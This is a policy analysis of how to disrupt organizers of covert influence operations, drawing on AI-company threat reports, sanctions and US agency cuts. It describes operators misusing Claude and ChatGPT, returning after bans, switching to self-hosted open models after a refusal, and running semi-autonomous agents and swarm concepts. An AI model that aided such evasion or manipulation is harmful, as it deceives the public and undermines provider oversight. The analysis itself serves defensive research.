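This should have been an easy case for going after an organizer. The firm is registered in a country with working courts, its owners are on public record, and an AI company has evidence of what the operators did. So far, the operators are confirmed to have lost only their Claude account and their secrecy. They can open an account with another AI company or run an open model themselves, unless the complaint or the investigation stops them.

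### A private company with government clients

Private companies that organize influence operations can't always be cut off from their money and clients. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts called "Data Center Bandwagon", whose users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

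They posed as Americans and produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, and fake accounts posted these on X. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, including Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response. OpenAI banned their ChatGPT accounts.

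The company's clients are part of the Chinese state, so its revenue is effectively state funding. Chinese courts are unlikely to punish it for serving those clients. OpenAI did not name the company, perhaps because it was not sure enough, so the company's other customers don't know they might have a reason to leave.

### The case for disrupting the market

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that policy should target the commercial market for manipulation. They mainly worry that AI swarms, groups of AI-controlled personas that remember past conversations, coordinate and adapt with little human supervision, will make manipulation cheaper and more effective. They expect regulation to meet political resistance, partly because domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of manipulative content. They also expect platforms'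 voluntary promises to be weak, since a platform can profit from fake accounts that inflate its engagement figures. They therefore want to make selling manipulation less profitable, since private firms already sell everything from fake likes to complete influence operations at very low prices.

Their proposals include paying nothing for content spread by malicious swarms, discounting fake engagement when platforms rank posts and share revenue, and publishing audited figures on bot traffic. They say safeguards must also cover parties, campaigns, officeholders and their contractors. Platforms that don't comply could lose access to advertising markets or app stores. The proposals also include an international network of researchers and institutions to investigate serious incidents. Governments could base sanctions on the network's verified reports.

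The list is sensible, but most of it would affect sellers only indirectly. Ending revenue sharing hurts people who earn money from platforms, as the Veles site owners did from advertising. A firm in Istanbul or a contractor in Moscow gets its money from clients, so it would lose nothing. Discounting fake engagement is more promising because it makes the product worse. If a million artificial views no longer bring a politician any real ones, the politician has less reason to buy them.

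Low prices make the market harder to disrupt because a firm with low costs can restart under another name and a new competitor needs little money to enter. Schroeder and colleagues don't test whether any of their measures would shrink the market. The spam studies suggest that shrinking it would take sustained complaints by someone with a direct interest. Drug companies and software makers had that interest because they were losing sales. The victims of a smear campaign are often opposition politicians or small organizations with much less money to pursue complaints.

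The verified incident reports would help with a problem that the Malaysian case exposed. An AI company's accusation rests on private records, so the accused firm can deny it. An independent body that had examined the evidence could give a court or sanctions office firmer grounds to act on.

### Are private firms easier to deter?

A firm should turn down a contract if the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the profit. Suppose a contract would earn $100,000. A marketing agency with ordinary clients might lose $2 million if exposed, so even a 5% chance of exposure would cancel the expected profit. A shell company with only $50,000 to lose would make money even if exposure were certain. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the threat of reputational damage deters only firms with valuable reputations.

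Some influence firms have banks, staff and clients who might leave. Anthropic found that in two of its cases a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside ordinary commercial work, and a French advertising agency was behind one network of fake news sites.

The British public relations firm Bell Pottinger shows how quickly that can happen. It had worked on a campaign in South Africa for a company owned by the Gupta family, businessmen close to President Jacob Zuma, and critics accused the campaign of inflaming racial tension. Its trade association expelled it in September 2017. Clients left, and within about a week the firm went into administration, a form of insolvency. It depended on large, respectable companies that did not want to be linked to the campaign. A firm that sells only covert manipulation has no such clients to lose, though its customers may still leave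 if its exposure could lead investigators to them.

Bell Pottinger's fall shows that exposure can destroy a firm, but not that it deters others. No researcher seems to have documented a firm turning down influence work because of what happened to another. The little evidence that exists suggests exposure doesn't deter firms. Anthropic described one commercial influence network in 2025 and has since found larger and more sophisticated operations, including several commercial ones. But it has also been looking harder, and it can't count the firms that decided against doing this work.

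State agencies are probably still harder to deter. The Social Design Agency was sanctioned repeatedly but kept its client, because the client was the government that the sanctions were meant to influence. A private firm can lose customers, and its home country may be willing to prosecute it, although the firm in Istanbul has not visibly lost customers or been prosecuted.

Buyers may have more to lose than sellers, since a politician caught paying for fake supporters could lose an election. Yet Anthropic could not confirm who had paid the French agency and named no client for the Malaysian platform, and OpenAI did not identify the Chinese company's provincial clients. As long as buyers can stay anonymous, closing down one firm mostly forces them to find another.

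## Does AI make organizers harder or easier to replace?

When a client loses its influence firm, how soon a replacement can start depends partly on how many trained people the work takes. Generative AI now does some of that work. This could make organizers better targets, because a few people may run a whole operation, or worse ones, because a successor needs fewer trained people to start again.

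### When the staff had a day off

Before generative AI, a large influence operation needed a large staff. At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week with a team of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Many of the 400 probably targeted audiences outside the United States, since the agency had a little over 80 people on its American project that July.

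Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, tested how much the agency's output depended on staff being at work. From 2.9 million English-language tweets that Twitter had attributed to the agency, they counted those posted during its day shift, 9 am to 9 pm Russian time. Trolling fell by 35% on Russian public holidays such as Victory Day. They excluded New Year's Day, which Americans also have off, and controlled for the season, the day of the week and American holidays. US news and internet traffic should have been normal on most of these holidays, so the most likely explanation is that the staff were at home. Original tweets fell more than retweets, which take less work.

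About two thirds of the tweets still appeared, so some employees must have worked through the holidays or scheduled posts in advance. The drop showed up only in the tweets Twitter attributed to the agency, not in three later sets of Russian tweets, but those sets are much smaller, so a similar drop in them would be hard to see.

Almond and colleagues also found that the Democrats' odds in 2016 betting markets peaked on Russian holidays, which is consistent with the trolls' absence helping them, but this finding relies on about 14 holidays in two years. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the agency's Twitter campaign that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of the content. The holiday study is much better evidence about what limited the agency's output than about the effects of that output.

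### One site before and after AI

A script that calls an AI model can run every day, including holidays such as Victory Day. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) measured other changes at DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, after it began using AI. Until September 2023, its operators copied stories almost word for word from a few other sites, mainly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted. The model also scored stories by importance, probably to help decide which ones to use, a job an editor would otherwise do.

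The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This estimate is cautious because the baseline leaves out the two months before the switch, when the site published less. The site also covered a wider range of topics, with more on crime, guns and foreign news. In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets persuaded readers, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible.

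Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators also hired people or otherwise changed their methods that September. If AI did cause the increase, it probably did so by letting the operators use almost any story, whereas before the switch they could use only stories that already had the right slant. Time saved on typing is an unlikely explanation, since copying and pasting is already quick.

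DC Weekly's biggest successes came from carefully invented stories. It helped spread more than a dozen of them, including one, repeated by members of the US Congress, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The rewritten news mostly made the site look real. An organizer who can invent stories like the one about the yachts and get them into circulation is harder to replace than the people who used to fill the rest of the site.

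The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and within months very similar sites appeared under the names of other American cities. Wack and colleagues see this as evidence that AI speeds up production. AI may have helped, but Doppelganger's operators restored their seized sites within a day mostly by moving the old articles to new domains, which takes no AI.

### One account behind 70 news sites

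The strongest example in favor of targeting organizers of AI-enabled operations is a French network that Anthropic disrupted in 2026. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency. A single Claude account produced the articles for about 70 fake news sites. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts.

The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The operators sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. In September 2025 several of the sites published almost identical articles about Congo's conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of the content drew little visible response, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two on the Breakout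 Scale.

Without AI, a firm would have needed writers or translators for all 20 languages, and losing one of these workers would have affected only part of the network. Here, one account supplied the whole network. Other cases in the same report were even smaller. One person in Bangladesh produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams that supported the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024. One person in Kenya had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 and used the same method to advertise shops.

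When so few people know how an operation works, an arrest or a sanction could remove all of them and leave no deputy to take over. Police could also easily reach an advertising agency in France. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it. Anthropic closed the account but does not report whether French authorities acted or whether the sites stopped publishing. Research on terrorist groups offers little support either, since Price did not find small groups more vulnerable to losing a leader.

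Concentration is also mostly found in small operations. One of the Iranian state propaganda institutions that Anthropic caught using Claude still relied on dozens of activists to repackage and spread its material. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese police effort, called "cyber special operations" internally, that used AI but still involved at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts. States that can afford large staffs don't seem to be dismissing them, and a large staff includes people who can take over from an organizer.

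### Methods that outlast the people who wrote them

Price thought losing a leader hurt terrorist groups partly because leaders avoided writing down how the group worked. People who use AI agents have to write it down, because the model needs instructions. Anthropic found operators who kept their doctrine in text files and reused them almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. One operator, whose work Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used a file that set out a mission to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Another was building a course to teach the method.

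An operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, went furthest. At least four of its operators worked for the group's media outlets, and they shared an AI agent whose memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. One operator had loaded the group's founding doctrine into the memory for the others to reuse. The agent could then produce content without someone directing each session.

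A new employee with those files could start work much sooner than one who had to learn from colleagues. The files do for a small team roughly what written procedures do for a bureaucracy, and Jordan thinks bureaucracy is one of the features that help groups survive the loss of a leader. AI can also do part of the organizer's job. The Iranian state institutions had Claude draft campaign plans, operating manuals and ministerial documents, which Anthropic thinks would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

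But files can't bring in clients or money, or settle disputes. The exiles still had a committee that approved content and managers who reviewed it. In the Kenyan case, the operator had chosen the messages before opening Claude. Written methods are also easier to steal. Politology's managers worried so much about leaked documents that they reorganized the company, and a leaked set of instructions would show investigators how an operation chooses its targets.

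### Changing models

An operation that depends on one AI company's model would be vulnerable to losing access to it, but few operations seem to depend on only one. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use several models. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI about banned users returning to its services, so the operator had probably been using both companies' models.

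The Chinese police case shows that a model's refusal may not stop an operation. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports suggesting that the police had carried out the operation anyway. According to OpenAI, the wider effort used AI models, especially Chinese ones, that the operators ran on their own computers.

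Developers of open-weight models publish the files that make them work, so they can't stop people who have already downloaded those files from using them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary computers wrote short political posts in the voices of invented people, at less cost and in less time. Nobody has yet tested these models in a real coordinated campaign.

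AI models are still weaker in many African languages than in English, so an operation aimed at speakers of those languages may still need local people who know the politics and the idiom. In those cases, local staff are a bigger constraint than the choice of model. Otherwise, AI models resemble the domain registrars in the spam studies, which many spammers used but could easily replace.

### Swarms without a centre

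Arresting an organizer might achieve even less if nobody needed to give daily orders. In the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about, each agent would adjust to its own surroundings and synchronize with a central node only occasionally.

A swarm might have no equivalent of the broker whose removal split the network in the earlier example. If its operator were arrested, the agents could carry on until somebody closed their accounts or the money for computing ran out. But if the agents still check in with a central node, seizing the server it runs on could do more damage than arresting whoever set it up. A swarm also still needs someone to choose its goal and pay its bills.

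This is still a forecast. In a later paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They set out four levels of automation:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates, summarizes or varies messages | Run the campaign |
| Coordinated personas | Supplies many accounts with distinct identities and aligned content | Direct most of the activity |
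| Adaptive campaigns | Changes messages or targets in response to engagement, and coordinates accounts | Supervise less |
| Goal-revising swarms | Changes intermediate goals and reassigns tasks among agents | Little, once the campaign is running |

The researchers regard the top level as speculative. The French network best fits the second level, because it ran hundreds of coordinated accounts that showed no sign of adapting by themselves. The Iranian exiles' agent was closer to the third, since it kept a memory and worked without constant direction, although people still approved the content. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying judgement, local knowledge and credible accounts while AI supplies volume. Such operations still have organizers whom a government could name.

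### What a faster recovery does to the arithmetic

In the running-time example, an operation whose organizer needed 182 days to recover after every 730 days of work ran 80% of the time. If AI cut the recovery to 30 days, because the new team needs few writers and can reuse the old files, the operation would run 96% of the time (730/760).

| What happens | Share of the time the operation runs | Days lost per year |
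|---|---|---|
| Organizer disrupted, 182 days to recover | 80% | 73 |
| Organizer disrupted, 100 days to recover | 88% | 44 |
| Organizer disrupted, 30 days to recover | 96% | 14 |
| Accounts closed every 20 days, 1 day to replace them | 95% | 17 |

With the shorter recovery, disrupting the organizer works slightly worse than ordinary account takedowns. To bring the operation back down to running 80% of the time, a government would have to disrupt the organizer after every 120 days of work, which is hard to imagine when each disruption involves gathering evidence and drafting sanctions. Combining disruption with account takedowns would leave the operation running 91% of the time, compared with 76% with the longer recovery.

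Both the 30-day and 182-day figures are invented, and AI can shorten only some parts of a recovery. A new team also needs a client and money. Politology needed 119 days after Prigozhin's death to sign a contract for new funds, and using a language model would not have made Russia's foreign intelligence service decide faster. If finding money takes 100 days, recovery takes at least that long, however quickly AI produces articles. The middle row of the table may therefore be more realistic for a firm that loses its funder, and the 30-day row for one that loses a manager but keeps its client.

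AI may also help operators replace closed accounts faster, but new accounts still have to find readers, and it isn't clear that AI speeds that up. OpenAI found that some posts from a single AI-generated batch received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none, and thought the accounts' popularity was a main reason. If text is easy to produce but popular accounts are scarce, AI weakens the case for disrupting organizers more than the case for closing accounts, at least for operations that depend on followers.

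### AI account bans as a middle course

Like a takedown, an AI account ban leaves the people behind the accounts free. But it affects how they produce content, which is closer to the organizer than posting is, and it can come earlier. Social media platforms usually see an operation once its posts are circulating, while an AI company may see it during planning. Anthropic says it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience, but the bans may not fully explain the lack of an audience, since many operations never find one anyway.

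How much a ban disrupts depends on how much of the work went through the banned accounts.

| Operation | What the banned accounts produced | What the ban left in place |
|---|---|---|
| French agency's network | Articles for about 70 sites | The sites, the X accounts and any clients |
| Bangladeshi livestreams | Headlines, false stories and prompts for images | Video channels, and any videos already scheduled |
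| Stop News | Articles, video scripts, some images | Other companies' AI tools, websites and video channels |
| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts, comments and logos | The institute's website, its articles and Telegram channels |

The Bangladeshi operator had a script that could schedule YouTube videos a month ahead, so new videos could have kept appearing for weeks after a ban. The operator had used 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind the operation to try again.

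Stop News, a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company, is the clearest example of a return after a ban. OpenAI first banned it in October 2024. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that it came back with the same fake news outlets, aimed at Africa and Britain. The operators now used ChatGPT mainly to write text, including scripts for short videos that they made with other companies' AI. They generated far fewer images than before.

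The ban and the publicity may still have disrupted the operators' work. Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* relays findings by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, about what seems to be the same operation. The operation's sites appeared to have been inactive since December, after reports by Meta and OpenAI. But an AI-generated newsreader was praising Russia on its TikTok channel in January 2025, so the operators may have paused the sites and continued with video.

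By August 2025 the main X account had 172 followers, and the operation's YouTube and TikTok newsreader channels had about 1,900 each. OpenAI corrected its rating from Category Three to Category Two because the first rating had relied on partnerships with British websites that turned out to be fictional. The operation seems never to have had much of an audience, so its small audience in 2025 is weak evidence of whether the ban worked.

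AI can play a small part in an influence operation, as it did with the International Burke Institute. The institute calls itself an expert community in Israel, and its website publishes research and an index of national sovereignty that flatters Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that users in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts and comments promoting the institute and to draw logos for related Telegram channels. The articles on the website did not come from OpenAI's models. Of 36 that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it credited to the wrong people. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

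Banning the ChatGPT accounts therefore removed some of the institute's advertising, but its website and Telegram audiences didn't depend on those accounts. Its Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. The institute rejected the allegations in a statement responding to coverage in the French newspaper *Le Monde*, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The investigation achieved more than the ban, because a few promotional posts led OpenAI to the operation's whole structure. AI companies can sometimes see who is giving the instructions, which platforms rarely can. The Iranian users whom Anthropic banned kept mentioning their institutions and jobs, and Anthropic connected all three accounts to named state bodies. Meta's reports often leave readers unsure who was in charge, and a sanctions office could use this kind of evidence to find out.

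That benefit would shrink if bans pushed operators towards models on their own computers, where no company sees what they type. Politology has already decided to switch, though more because of leaks than bans. An AI company that discovers an operation must therefore choose between closing the accounts at once and watching long enough to learn who is behind them, a choice Innes described for platforms. Watching has a greater downside for an AI company than for a platform, because the company's own model would be writing the propaganda.

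### What AI has left to people

AI has so far changed the routine parts of the work most. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who asked ChatGPT for code to manage interactions on several platforms and used it to tidy lists of usernames and polish their work reports. These are tasks for junior staff, so an organizer who mainly supervised such staff has become easier to replace.

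In October 2026, OpenAI described two newly discovered operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI said they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier. The research institute in the Russian operation, Dark Clark, relied largely on local recruits. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an article published the same month, DiResta (2026) accepted that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns but questioned whether they influence public opinion.

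The Iranian operation depended on seven invented journalists, who pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. ChatGPT improved the articles and drafted the pitches. The operators also used it to write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. The articles did much better, with about a dozen outlets carrying nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million followers on Facebook.

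Any AI model could have polished those articles. The operators' main asset was a set of bylines that editors had accepted for 15 months, and a new ChatGPT account won't restore it if the editors find out who was writing to them. OpenAI did not publicly name any of the outlets, so readers, and perhaps some of the editors, may still not know who was behind the articles.

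## Who can act against organizers, and at what cost?

OpenAI could close the ChatGPT accounts behind the seven invented journalists just by establishing that the users were breaking its rules. To punish whoever employed those users, a government would have to name someone and produce evidence. To arrest anyone, it would also need the suspect to be within reach of its own police or a friendly country's. Organizers therefore face action much less often than accounts do.

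### What each actor has to prove

A platform can close a network within days of spotting signs of coordination, even if it never learns who was in charge. It writes its own rules and can restore an account it closed by mistake. AI companies are in much the same position.

Sanctions require more evidence than that, but less than a criminal conviction. In Britain, a minister needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a person took part in the activity. In the EU, all 27 governments have to agree, and until spring 2026 these included Viktor Orbán's, which the Social Design Agency was trying to keep in power. The EU's courts can also annul a listing that has no solid factual basis. American prosecutors need only show probable cause to get an indictment from a grand jury, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, in nearly all cases, the defendant's presence in court.

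| Who | What they see best | What they can do | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media platforms | Logins, devices and links between accounts | Close accounts, block links | Knowledge of who pays and gives orders |
| AI companies | Plans and drafts, before anyone posts them | Close accounts, refuse requests | A view of what happens after posting |
| Prosecutors | Bank records and private messages | Indict people, seize domains and money | Custody of suspects abroad |
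| Sanctions authorities | Intelligence and public evidence | Freeze assets, ban travel and payments | Reach beyond their own banks and borders |
| Militaries and intelligence services | Foreign networks from the inside | Cut connections, disrupt systems | Evidence they are willing to publish |
| Journalists and researchers | Leaked files, insiders, traces on many platforms | Publish names, alert companies | Any power to compel |

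### How cases pass from one actor to another

No actor in the table can take a case from the first fake account to a punished organizer alone. Platforms hold technical signals such as IP addresses and login patterns. As DiResta explains, these might convince Twitter that a network was operating from China, but they did not always establish who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. Anthropic, by contrast, cannot see what happens once an operation goes live.

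Researchers can supply information that others lack. Anthropic began its Central African inquiry after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project run by INPACT, which also independently confirmed the identities of the people in the network. INPACT had documents and names but could not see what the coordinator typed. Anthropic had access to that text but might not have looked at it without the tip.

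The EU's November 2026 sanctions on Social Design Agency employees followed a similar route, since The Insider had identified staff from the agency's hacked files. The EU listed them for their work on what the agency called its "European counter-campaign" and "Ukrainian counter-campaign". In all, the EU sanctioned 30 people and two organizations that day. The Kremlin had decided to launch the European campaign in the summer of 2022, so the staff had worked on it for up to four years before the EU sanctioned them.

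Some investigations stop before they identify an organizer. OpenAI shared what it knew about the International Burke Institute with Meta, which disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also found that the operators had tried to plant fabricated papers by invented authors on academic sites. But the institute lists no founder or leader, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and nobody signed its statement rejecting the accusations, so a sanctions office would have had no person to list. The institute's website was still publishing after the exposure.

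Government action can also help companies. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on the site myParliament, a social media company's representative said that governments and police often have the best view of operators who behave more like spies. The representative wanted them to share more information, and said that sanctions and the Tenet Media indictment had helped others to act. Sanctions can help prosecutors too, since the US government's legal case for seizing Doppelganger's domains rested partly on earlier sanctions.

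This arrangement is weak because a case can stall whenever one participant stops sharing information. OpenAI described the Chinese "Data Center Bandwagon" operation in June 2026, and X announced its takedown of what looks like part of the same network nearly three months later. DiResta, who remembers when platforms regularly shared their findings with each other, found the delay remarkable.

### What the United States took apart

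The US government has closed or shrunk most of the offices that passed information between these actors. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, shut down in December 2024 after Congress did not extend its mandate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025, according to The Japan Times (2025).

Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on her first day in office, in February 2025. The task force had investigated foreign operations and, according to Lawfare, occasionally gave platforms information. Bondi's memo, the Justice Department's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), as quoted by FARA.us, also limits criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, or a related law on foreign agents, to conduct that resembles traditional espionage.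 The department's specialists now concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. The Tenet Media charges relied partly on the Foreign Agents Registration Act, so prosecutors might not be able to bring the same case today.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked foreign influence campaigns for the intelligence agencies. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* describes it as the last federal body dedicated to that work. Her office, the ODNI, called the center redundant because other units already monitored foreign influence, and accused the previous administration of using it to justify censorship. The ODNI expected the change to save at least $7 million a year, about 1% of the savings it claimed for the whole reorganization, so the censorship argument probably mattered more than the money.

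Other offices took over many of the center's duties, which left the work fragmented, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026). It also says that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation in elections.

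Preparations for the November 2026 midterm elections started late. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March did not address foreign threats to US elections, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). In the spring, General Joshua Rudd, the new head of Cyber Command, told senators he did not know whether anyone had set up the Election Security Group. The Record says this joint military and intelligence team has helped protect elections since 2018, and a CNN report carried by KEYT says it would normally have been briefing Congress by then. By May, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had put two officials in charge of intelligence work on election threats, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026).

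Some capacity returned in the autumn. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Cyber Command and the Pentagon's intelligence agencies to find and disrupt foreign interference. ABC News' *Hegseth directs military cyber forces to use 'every authorized asset'* (2026) describes the order as routine. In October, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees said they were getting better access under a new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, according to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026). A State Department contractor also advertised for researchers who could map bot networks, which was much of the work of the closed offices and their academic partners.

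But state officials and companies were still reporting less federal help, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (2026). That matters for going after organizers because platforms need the names and leads that governments hold. The timing was also poor, since that month OpenAI exposed Dark Clark and the Iranian operation, the first campaigns it considered high-impact, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

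### Military action

A military can disrupt an organizer's computers without a foreign court's permission or published evidence, which makes cyber operations the quickest way to act against an organizer in a hostile country. But these operations depend heavily on who is in office. In 2025 Hegseth paused Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia, as *Defense Secretary Hegseth pauses the Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia* reports. The order did not cover the CIA or the National Security Agency. In April 2025, President Trump fired Cyber Command's head, General Tim Haugh, according to CNN (2026).

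Secrecy also makes the work hard to supervise. Klippenstein (2026), in *How the Military Will Hack the Election*, uses leaked documents and unnamed officers to describe a cyber unit called Task Force Raider. He reports that the unit deletes social media posts, takes down websites, and has sent more than 3 million text and voice messages to people in "countries of interest". One retired officer objected to "influencing the influencers", fearing that the government would end up able to control Americans' speech. Klippenstein is openly hostile to the effort, and his article does not establish that the unit has removed any American's posts. But outsiders can't check whether it has, whereas a defendant can challenge an indictment in court.

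### What Europe does instead

Britain and the EU have been adding powers while the United States has been giving some up. Britain created a criminal offence of foreign interference in 2023. Since July 2025 it has also required people to register if they carry out political influence activities for a foreign state, with stricter rules for those working for Russia or Iran. The EU has mainly widened its sanctions, most recently to the Social Design Agency's staff.

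European governments can freeze assets and refuse visas, but most of the companies that hold the evidence are American. The governments can still learn from published reports, as the EU did from The Insider. This leaves much of the work to journalists and hackers, who choose their own targets and may not find the next agency.

### Accusing the wrong people

Wrongly sanctioning a person does more harm than wrongly closing an account, because the person can lose access to a bank and the accusation will remain online. Mistakes are easy to make. In October 2026 a popular meme claimed that pro-Trump accounts had gone silent after Ukraine struck data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Analysts found that the data cited for this claim did not establish any collapse in bot activity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Operation Quiet Piggy' Goes Viral as Users Claim MAGA Accounts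 Went Silent* (2026).

Asking who benefits can also mislead professionals. Many articles from the French network that Anthropic closed supported the Congolese government's position, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the network. The Bangladeshi operator favoured the Awami League, but Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work. AI removes some clues, such as the language mistakes that once exposed Russian campaigns.

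The best protection against penalizing the wrong people is evidence from independent sources, as in the Central African case. People on a sanctions list can also go to court, but a firm can lose its clients long before a judge rules. The sensible rule is to require more evidence for heavier penalties, even though some real organizers will escape.

### Lawful speech and political opponents

Much of what influence operations publish is legal. Tenet's commentators were free to express their views, and prosecutors objected to the hidden Russian money. Sanctions can reach beyond hidden funding. In December 2025 the EU sanctioned Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss army colonel living in Brussels who gave his opinions openly under his own name, describing him as a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda. Punishing hidden payments, fake identities or forged documents is much easier to defend than punishing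 someone for repeating a foreign government's arguments. Covert operations usually involve at least one of these deceptions, so a government that punishes only deception can still act against most of them.

American conservatives argue that efforts against foreign influence led to censorship at home. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the Global Engagement Center "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). The ODNI's main example is Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop. The ODNI claims that intelligence officials had coordinated with Twitter and other platforms on their responses to the story, but does not say that the officials told Twitter to block it.

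DiResta helped run an election research project that critics accuse of acting as the government's proxy. She says the center sent the project 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. By her account, her team thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and none included a request to remove anything. She is defending her own work, but her claims are specific and concern documents that others can read. The laptop case is still a fair warning, because Twitter suppressed a newspaper's reporting and Twitter's chief executive later called that a mistake.

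Political leaders can also accuse opponents of being part of an influence operation, as some American politicians did when they blamed China for opposition to data centres. Such accusations can do more harm when the leader can also sanction the accused as "organizers", and the forged dossiers in the Malaysian case suggest how someone might manufacture the evidence. Independent courts and outside experts who can inspect the evidence are a good safeguard where they exist. In a country without them, account takedowns by a foreign company may be safer than prosecutions, since the company can't jail anyone.

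### Publicity and waiting

Publicity can help an organizer impress its client, as it did for the Social Design Agency. The company representative who testified in Canada said their company therefore avoids speculating about influence and tries to report critically on how well operations worked. This is a good partial solution, because a report that gives names and evidence and shows that the audience was tiny is harder to present to the Kremlin as a success than one that calls the campaign a grave threat.

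Leaving accounts open while investigators look for the organizer gives the operation more time to run. Using the invented figures from the running-time example, suppose a platform can either keep closing accounts every 20 days or leave them alone for 90 days in the hope that a government will then disrupt the organizer and stop the operation for 182 days. Waiting gives the operation about 4 extra days of running time, while a successful disruption would prevent about 173 days. Waiting therefore reduces the operation's expected running time if the chance of success is above about 2.5%.

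The answer changes if each new account needs 10 days to find readers. The operation then gains 47 days with an audience while the platform waits, and it loses only 87 such days if the organizer is stopped, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of stopping the organizer is above 54%.

| | Organizer needs 182 days to recover | Organizer needs 30 days to recover |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts find readers at once | Wait if the chance is above 2.5% | Wait if the chance is above 15% |
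| New accounts need 10 days to find readers | Wait if the chance is above 54% | Never wait |

A platform can rarely be confident of a 54% chance of success, because success depends on a government that may not act. But a platform can close accounts and still give investigators the evidence it has already collected. It could also leave the accounts open to monitor them but stop recommending their posts, which would limit the harm, though attentive operators might notice the fall in views.

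### How likely is punishment?

Action against organizers is weakest on certainty of punishment, which matters most for deterrence. Before an organizer is punished, someone has to detect the operation and identify the organizer, a government has to decide to act, and the action has to reach the organizer. If each of these four steps succeeds half the time, the overall risk of punishment is about 6%. For the risk to reach the 30% threshold that Tyler cites, each step would have to succeed about 74% of the time. An account takedown requires only detection and a decision by the platform.

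The American cuts make it less likely that operations will be detected and the people behind them identified, because the FBI task force helped with both. Bondi's memo also makes prosecution less likely when those people are identified. By contrast, the EU's decision to list ordinary employees raises the risk for everyone who works there, at least while leaks keep supplying names.

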